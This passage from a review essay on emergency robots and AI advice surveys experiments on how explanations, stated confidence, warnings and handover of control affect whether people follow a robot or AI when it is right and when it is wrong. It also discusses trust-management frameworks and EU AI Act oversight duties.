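A robot can also lose people's trust by doing the right thing without telling them why. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire because it was helping someone leave the building, out of the player's sight. It told half of the players only "I'm busy" and told the others that it had to help someone evacuate first. It came back to help after 30 seconds.

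| Robot's message | Trust before the refusal (out of 10) | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Had to help someone evacuate | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The explanation did not prevent the first drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, compared with only about halfway without an explanation. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and consider the reason later.

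A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, showed much less benefit from the explanation. Trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 among players who got the curt message and by 5.8 among those who got the explanation. The researchers emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size.

The explanation probably made trust more accurate in this game, because it was true and the robot was still working properly. But the players couldn't check it, and a faulty robot with a good excuse might have regained just as much trust. "I'm busy" is also an abrupt answer, so part of the benefit may have come from the explanation's politer tone.

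Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, came closer to testing calibration because they varied both whether the robot explained itself and whether its decision turned out well. Their 82 volunteers, mostly students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission to collect supplies dropped by helicopter. When the robot suddenly left the planned route, it told half of the volunteers that the river had dried up and that it had found a faster way, but gave the rest no explanation. The team then either crossed the dry riverbed and arrived two minutes early, or hit quicksand and failed the mission.

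Trust fell when the robot changed its route without explanation but stayed stable when it explained why. Just after the change, the two groups differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Among people who heard the explanation, trust did not differ significantly between those whose new route would succeed and those whose new route led to quicksand, so the explanation protected trust in the bad decision as well as the good one.

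The result of the mission then had a large effect on how people rated the robot. People whose team succeeded rated it 1.6 points higher than people whose team failed, and the size of this difference did not depend on whether the robot had explained itself. So people who heard an explanation still learned from the failure, but only after the mission was lost.

The volunteers could not see the river when the robot turned, so they could not check the reason it gave. They also had to stay close to the robot, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation would have changed their behavior. The robot that explained itself gave spoken updates throughout the mission, while the other was silent. Kox and colleagues doubt that speech alone explains the difference in trust, because the updates had no effect on trust during a training mission that went as planned.

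### Explanations that help people judge

Studies of AI advice measure calibration more directly than most robot studies, because researchers can count how often people accept right and wrong answers. Some give little reason to expect explanations to help. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 online volunteers predicted whether students would drop out of university, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. They spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 45% of cases, and 87% of those tested missed an instruction hidden in it. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, but the AI was right 73% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting all its predictions.

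People who trust an AI more may check it less. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that volunteers who trusted an AI fact-checker more tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less, though these correlations were small. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, regardless of its content.

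The right explanation can improve judgement. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. People could compare these explanations with the question in front of them. A guide robot might similarly say that there is smoke on the left-hand stairs, which an evacuee can check by looking.

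In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) obtained larger improvements by tailoring explanations to the person. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from text descriptions, all with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. After each of 30 problems, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

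The AI gave reasons for its answer only when a person's trust was below 5, or reasons it might be wrong only when trust was above 8. When trust was low, the supporting reasons reduced rejection of correct advice by 13–31%. When trust was high, the opposing reasons reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23%. Both made final decisions more accurate. Giving supporting reasons every time was less useful and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overtrust, without any explanation.

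These methods would be hard to use in an evacuation. Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait 15 seconds before they could act on advice that came with supporting reasons, and relied on them to report their trust after every problem. When the researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, they could not reliably identify when it was too low or too high. A guide robot that has just encountered someone in a corridor would have even less behaviour to infer trust from.

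## How should a robot or AI system show its limits in an emergency?

A robot should show its limits in a way that makes people stop following it when it is wrong, without causing many of them to ignore it when it is right. In simulations, a confidence figure attached to each piece of advice has done this, and so has a plainly worded warning given when someone relies on a failing machine. General disclaimers and on-screen gauges have had much less effect. These results all come from volunteers, most of whom had many rounds to learn what a signal meant, whereas an evacuee may have a few seconds to make a single decision. A guide robot with low confidence in its route may therefore do best to point to the marked exit, but nobody appears to have tested this.

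### A test for any signal

In Penn State's *Engineering professor receives NSF CAREER Award to advance robot ethics research*, Wagner says that researchers need to know whether people will trust a robot enough to follow it, and whether they will follow it when it is broken. These two questions suggest scoring a robot's signal by subtracting how often people follow the robot when it is wrong from how often they follow it when it is right. A signal that makes everyone follow the robot all the time scores zero, while one that makes people follow it whenever it is right and never when it is wrong scores 100 percentage points.

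In an invented example, a guide robot is right 90% of the time, and a wrong lead is never safe. People's own route is safe 80% of the time. If *f* is the share who follow the robot when it is right and *g* is the share who follow it when it is wrong, the share who reach safety is:

0.9 × [f + 0.8(1 − f)] + 0.1 × 0.8(1 − g)

| Signal | Follow when right | Follow when wrong | Difference | Reach safety |
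|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 89.5% |
| Selective | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 93.8% |
| Off-putting | 40% | 0% | 40 points | 87.2% |

The selective signal saves more people than the persuasive one, although fewer people follow the robot. The off-putting signal also makes people more likely to follow a correct robot than a wrong one, but it drives so many away from a correct robot that it saves fewer people than the persuasive signal. Designers therefore need to look at how often people follow the robot when it is right and when it is wrong, as well as the difference between the two rates.

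A general disclaimer can do little to help people tell a robot's right answers from its wrong ones, because it is the same in both cases. The robot in the laboratory simulation of drone warfare gave such a disclaimer. The averages that Holbrook and colleagues report imply that, when the robot disagreed with volunteers, they adopted its answer about 72% of the time if it was right and 53% if it was wrong. The robot's advice was random, so the 19-point gap must have come from the volunteers' own memory of the images.

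### Confidence attached to each report

The best evidence for stated confidence comes from two experiments with a simulated scout robot. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), 140 online volunteers searched buildings in a virtual town. The robot scanned each building and reported it as safe or dangerous. The volunteer then chose whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without it killed the volunteer's character and restarted the mission. Some volunteers had a robot that was always right, while others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes failed to detect gunmen.

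The robot gave its verdict alone, with a confidence figure such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or with a list of what each sensor had detected. Volunteers working with the faulty robot succeeded in 97% of missions when it stated its confidence, 94% when it listed its sensor readings and 52% when it gave only its verdict.

Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018), in *Is It My Looks?*, again tested the effect of a robot stating its confidence, this time with 61 students at a US military school. Each student completed eight missions with robots of different designs, and every robot was wrong about 3 of 15 buildings. Students made the correct choice 85% of the time when the robot stated its confidence and 69% when it did not.

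Neither experiment reports how often people followed the robot when it was right and when it was wrong. The table gives estimates of both rates, based on how often people followed the robot overall and how often they chose correctly. The 2016 estimates are rougher because volunteers who restarted a mission saw some buildings twice.

| Faulty robot's message | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Difference |
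|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, verdict only | 78% | 57% | 21 points |
| 2016, with sensor readings | 91% | 33% | 58 points |
| 2016, with confidence | 96% | 28% | 68 points |
| 2018, verdict only | 86% | 100% | −14 points |
| 2018, with confidence | 90% | 34% | 56 points |

In 2018, students rated their trust in the robot's ability at 5.1 out of 7 with the confidence figure and 3.0 without it, but they followed the robot less often with the figure (79% of the time, compared with 89%). They followed it less because they could tell when to ignore it, so a drop in how often people follow a robot is not always a sign of lost trust.

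The confidence figure was useful because it was low when the robot was wrong. The faulty camera often conflicted with the other sensors, which lowered the robot's confidence in its wrong reports. The volunteers also learned after each building whether the robot had been right, so they could work out how low the figure had to be before they should ignore a report. An evacuee who hears "78% confident" once has no chance to learn this. If their own route is safe 80% of the time, they should reject the robot's, but nobody could judge such a small difference in a smoky corridor.

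Stating the robot's confidence did not help people understand what was wrong with it. Students correctly identified the part that needed repair 28% of the time when the robot stated its confidence and 41% of the time when it did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that students who were not told the robot's confidence had to study its mistakes more closely. Knowing which part has failed would matter more to an operator than to an evacuee, because an operator who knows that a camera has failed can still use the microphone.

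Changing a robot's appearance seems to have less effect. In a 2018 column for Communications of the ACM, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard recommend avoiding humanlike features in some robots because these can give people a false sense of familiarity. In the 2018 experiment, students at first trusted a machine-like robot more than a doglike one (4.4 compared with 3.6 out of 7), but the difference disappeared after one mission and had no significant effect on whether they followed the robot.

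### Warning someone who relies too much

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested warnings that appeared only when a person seemed to be relying on a machine too much. In the test, 116 online volunteers flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather. When a thunderstorm began, its accuracy fell to 50%, while volunteers who examined the pictures were right about 86% of the time.

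A gauge on the screen showed all the volunteers that the drone had become less reliable. Volunteers in four of the five groups also got a warning if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had already chosen it at either of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes or the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea."

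| Signal | Used automation in good weather | Used automation in the storm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge only | 85% | 78% | 7 points |
| Gauge and cartoon drone | 80% | 63% | 17 points |
| Gauge and falling tone | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Gauge and red triangle | 89% | 63% | 26 points |
| Gauge and sentence | 83% | 37% | 46 points |

People who had only the gauge did not significantly change their behaviour, even though they could see and hear the storm. The written sentence was the only warning that did significantly better than the gauge alone. Okamura and Yamada suggest that it worked because it referred to the person's choice, while the other warnings only signalled that something was wrong. They also think the thunder and the drone's noise may have masked the tone, and masking would be an even bigger problem next to a fire alarm.

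In the storm, volunteers who received the sentence were right at 72% of checkpoints, compared with 60% for those with only the gauge, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. However, a measure of how well they distinguished potholes from clear road improved significantly.

The gauge and the scout robot's confidence figure gave volunteers similar information, but only the confidence figure changed what they did. The robot stated its confidence in the same message as its verdict, just before the volunteer had to choose. The gauge was in a corner of the screen, and volunteers had to connect it to the decision themselves.

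Warnings are harder to design than the drone experiment suggests. The researchers controlled the drone's reliability, so the software never warned anyone who was right to rely on it. A real system would sometimes give false warnings. The rule also needs at least two choices to detect a pattern, and an evacuee may make only one. If a guide robot's software can detect the first wrong turn, the robot should change direction instead of warning people.

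### What a robot can do when it is unsure

A robot can also show its limits without giving a number or a warning. The smoke experiment suggests that a robot's failure has to be visible when people decide whether to follow it. Some volunteers followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken, perhaps because its sign was lit and its arms pointed to an exit when the alarm went off. A guide robot that has failed should at least switch off its emergency sign and lower its arms.

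A robot that fails should do more than stop, because people may stop too, as two of the smoke volunteers did. Idle robots nearby also annoyed people in the Bristol experiment and the hotel corridor game. These results suggest that a failed robot should move out of the way if it can and tell people where to go before it shuts down.

When a robot has low confidence in its route, it may be most useful for it to send people to the marked exit. Suppose the robot from the earlier example has high confidence in 80% of emergencies and is right in 97.5% of those. In the other 20%, it is right only 60% of the time. If everyone follows its route every time, 90% reach safety overall. If it instead points to the marked exit whenever its confidence is low, and that exit is safe in 80% of those cases, 94% reach safety. This is about as good as the selective signal, but nobody has to interpret a signal or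 decide to stop following the robot.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. Smoke that interferes with the robot may also block the marked exit, and the benefit disappears if that exit is safe only 60% of the time when the robot's confidence is low. The robot also has to detect when its route is doubtful. Still, the volunteers in the smoke paid so much attention to the robot that many missed the exit sign, so a robot that pointed to the sign could help people notice it.

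A robot can also make clear whether a human controls it. The students who imagined being trapped with Survivor Buddy could barely tell who was speaking unless they had heard an explanation beforehand. Evacuees may face the same problem, since early guide robots may well be remotely operated, like the one Nayyar and colleagues used in 2023.

Knowing that a human is in control should raise trust only if the human can see the danger, and the operators at the World Trade Center often could not. A message such as "A firefighter can see and hear you" is more useful than "This robot has an operator", as long as the message stops as soon as the connection fails. None of the guide-robot experiments compared people who knew about a human operator with people who did not.

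### Smoke, noise and seconds

Signals that work on a computer screen may fail in a burning building. The table compares what each signal requires of an evacuee. Most of the problems listed are inferred from the experiments, because nobody has compared these signals in the same emergency.

| Signal | What the evacuee must do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Compare a number with their own chances | Takes thought and practice |
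| Warning about over-reliance | Notice it and change course | May come after the only choice |
| Lights off and arms down | Realise that the robot has failed | Smoke may hide it |
| Pointing to the marked exit | Follow the robot as before | The exit may also be unsafe |
| Stopping or withdrawing | Find another way out | People may wait for the robot |
| Saying who is in control | Understand what the operator can see | An alarm may drown it out |

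Evacuees need the least effort to understand a robot that points to the marked exit, and the most to interpret one that states its confidence. A robot could combine a gesture with a few words, such as "Go back. Use the green exit", so that people who cannot see the gesture may still hear the instruction. Okamura and Yamada tentatively recommend cues that people will notice in their surroundings and that suggest what to do next, which supports this kind of wording.

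Evacuees may not have time for longer messages. It may be better to give reasons to responders, who have time to ask about them, or during fire drills.

### Could a hesitant robot cost lives?

A robot that expresses doubt may lose followers it would have led to safety. How much this matters depends on how reliable the robot is. In the example with a 90% reliable robot, each percentage-point drop in following when the robot is right reduces the share of people who reach safety by 0.18 points (0.9 × 0.2). Each point drop when it is wrong increases that share by 0.08 points (0.1 × 0.8). A signal of doubt therefore increases the share who reach safety only if it reduces following more than 2.25 times as much when the robot is wrong as when it is right.

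The required ratio rises quickly with reliability, from 4.75 for a robot that is right 95% of the time to almost 25 for one that is right 99% of the time. A signal that makes 5% of people abandon the 99% reliable robot when it is right does more harm than good, even if everyone abandons the robot when it is wrong.

People may follow a correct robot less often when it states its confidence. In the 2016 scout experiment, volunteers whose robot was always right followed it 93.4% of the time when it gave only its verdict and 87.8% when it stated its confidence. The difference was not statistically significant, and the groups had only 30 and 23 people. If the drop is real, stating confidence would still be worthwhile for a robot that is right 90% of the time, since the 5.6-point loss would be offset if people followed the robot about 13 points less often when it was wrong. The estimated reductions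 were 29 points in the 2016 experiment and 66 in 2018. With the faulty robots, stated confidence also seems to have made people more willing to follow correct reports, so expressing doubt when it is warranted may not reduce how often people follow a robot overall.

The objection is therefore strongest against robots that constantly express doubt and very reliable robots that give frequent warnings. But a robot that is 99% reliable in tests may be much less reliable in smoke. Designers who remove its warnings so that people keep following it are assuming that it will be as reliable in a real fire as it was in the tests.

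### Managing trust during a mission

Responders who work with a robot for hours have more ways to adjust their trust than evacuees do. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) outline a framework for adjusting trust before, during and after a mission. The framework aims for "satisficing" trust, meaning trust that is good enough for the task.

Before the mission, team members answer a short questionnaire about how much they trust the robot. A briefing then explains how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail. The team also agrees on rules for variable autonomy, in which control passes between robot and human during a mission. For instance, a slow robot mapping an empty building might work alone, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians would need closer human control. If a robot has to choose between watching a building and helping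 a civilian escape, it should pass the decision to a person.

During the mission, the system estimates trust from behaviour, because questionnaires would interrupt dangerous work. It might record how often people give the robot a task, override it or stay away from it. In some teams, it could also use heart rate or eye movements. Each robot keeps one probabilistic estimate of how much its teammates trust it and another of how much it should trust them, and updates both as new evidence arrives.

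The system then compares the estimated trust with what the task requires and chooses among several responses:

- If trust is too low, the robot can explain its actions or apologise.
- If trust is too high for the robot's abilities, the system can dampen it with a timely warning about the robot's limits.
- If the task demands more trust than a robot should have, a human can take over some or all of the control.

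After the mission, the team reviews the records and simulates what might have happened if the system had responded differently.

The framework's main advantage is that it treats lowering trust as a normal part of the work. It also lets the team hand over control instead of trying to persuade a doubtful operator. But the framework is an outline that nobody has tested as a whole, and some of its measurements are weak, such as the one based on the link between trust and coordinated movement in the Bristol experiment.

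Signs of low trust are easy to misread. Webb and Hunt list more manual overrides and closer monitoring among the signs that could prompt a robot to repair trust. If an operator is overriding a drone because its camera has fogged up, an apology or a reassuring explanation is the wrong response. The system has to check the robot's reliability before it tries to change anyone's trust. It also needs a human ready to take over, but an operator who has not been following the robot's work may need time to understand its situation.

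Webb and Hunt acknowledge that teams formed in an emergency could not use every part of the framework. Evacuees could use even less of it, since nobody will survey them before a fire. People who regularly work in a building could still get a version of the briefing during fire drills, including a demonstration of what the robot does when it fails.

### Robots that detect overtrust

Wagner's group is trying to build guide robots that recognise and correct overtrust during an evacuation. Penn State's project description, *CAREER*, lists $500,000 in funding from the US National Science Foundation and dates of June 2021 to May 2027. The researchers plan to study what leads people to trust a robot too much, develop ways for a robot to detect this, and find commands and explanations that correct it. The project also aims to develop robots that can assert authority, which could make overtrust worse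 if a robot did so while lost.

Much of the group's published work since 2021 is about observing evacuees and predicting their behavior. Nayyar and colleagues used video from their 2023 evacuation to model how people move behind a robot, and *Near Real-Time Position Tracking for Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023) describes tracking people's positions. The group's virtual reality system also records eye movements. No published experiment appears to have shown a robot detecting overtrust in an evacuee and reducing it.

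A robot will have difficulty detecting overtrust because someone who follows it for good reasons looks much like someone who overtrusts it. To tell them apart, the robot has to estimate how reliable its route is, and if the estimate shows that the route is bad, it can correct the route without monitoring anyone's behaviour. Monitoring people would be more useful after the robot has tried to send them away. If someone is still standing beside it, it could repeat the instruction or call a responder.

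### AI advice without a robot

Software that gives advice on a screen must also detect its own mistakes before it can warn anyone about them. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an image classifier, software that labels what is in a picture. Both were right 80% of the time. One based its confidence on the probability it gave to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

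Each of the two rounds had eight volunteers. They had five seconds to decide whether to label an image themselves or leave it to the classifier, which displayed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance". In the first round, they reported about 34% more trust in the version with the better self-assessment. Across the study, Warmsley and colleagues report about 40% more trust, 5% better team performance, and less over- and under-reliance. The sample was tiny, but the experiment shows that people can use a simple request for help within seconds.

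One of the classifier's rules would be dangerous in an emergency. In the first round, each time a person ignored its request for help, the classifier lowered the confidence level below which it would ask, so it asked less often afterwards. An overloaded dispatcher who ignored several warnings could cause such a system to stop giving them.

More information does not always help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a paper on advice from language models, notes that explanations have sometimes failed to improve people's trust in AI or have increased over-reliance. Doctors did benefit from well-timed reasons against an AI's diagnosis, but they had longer to think than the volunteers labelling images. None of these experiments involved emergency calls or people asking a chatbot for help in a crisis, so they cannot show which warnings would work in those situations.

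The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes AI as high-risk if it evaluates emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, sets their priorities, or triages emergency patients. Developers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date in force may have changed.

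The Act does not set a test for whether overseers resist bad advice. The disclaimer in the drone warfare study suggests that awareness alone may achieve little. An emergency service could check this by inserting known errors into training calls, then comparing how often dispatchers accept the system's advice when it is right and when it is wrong.
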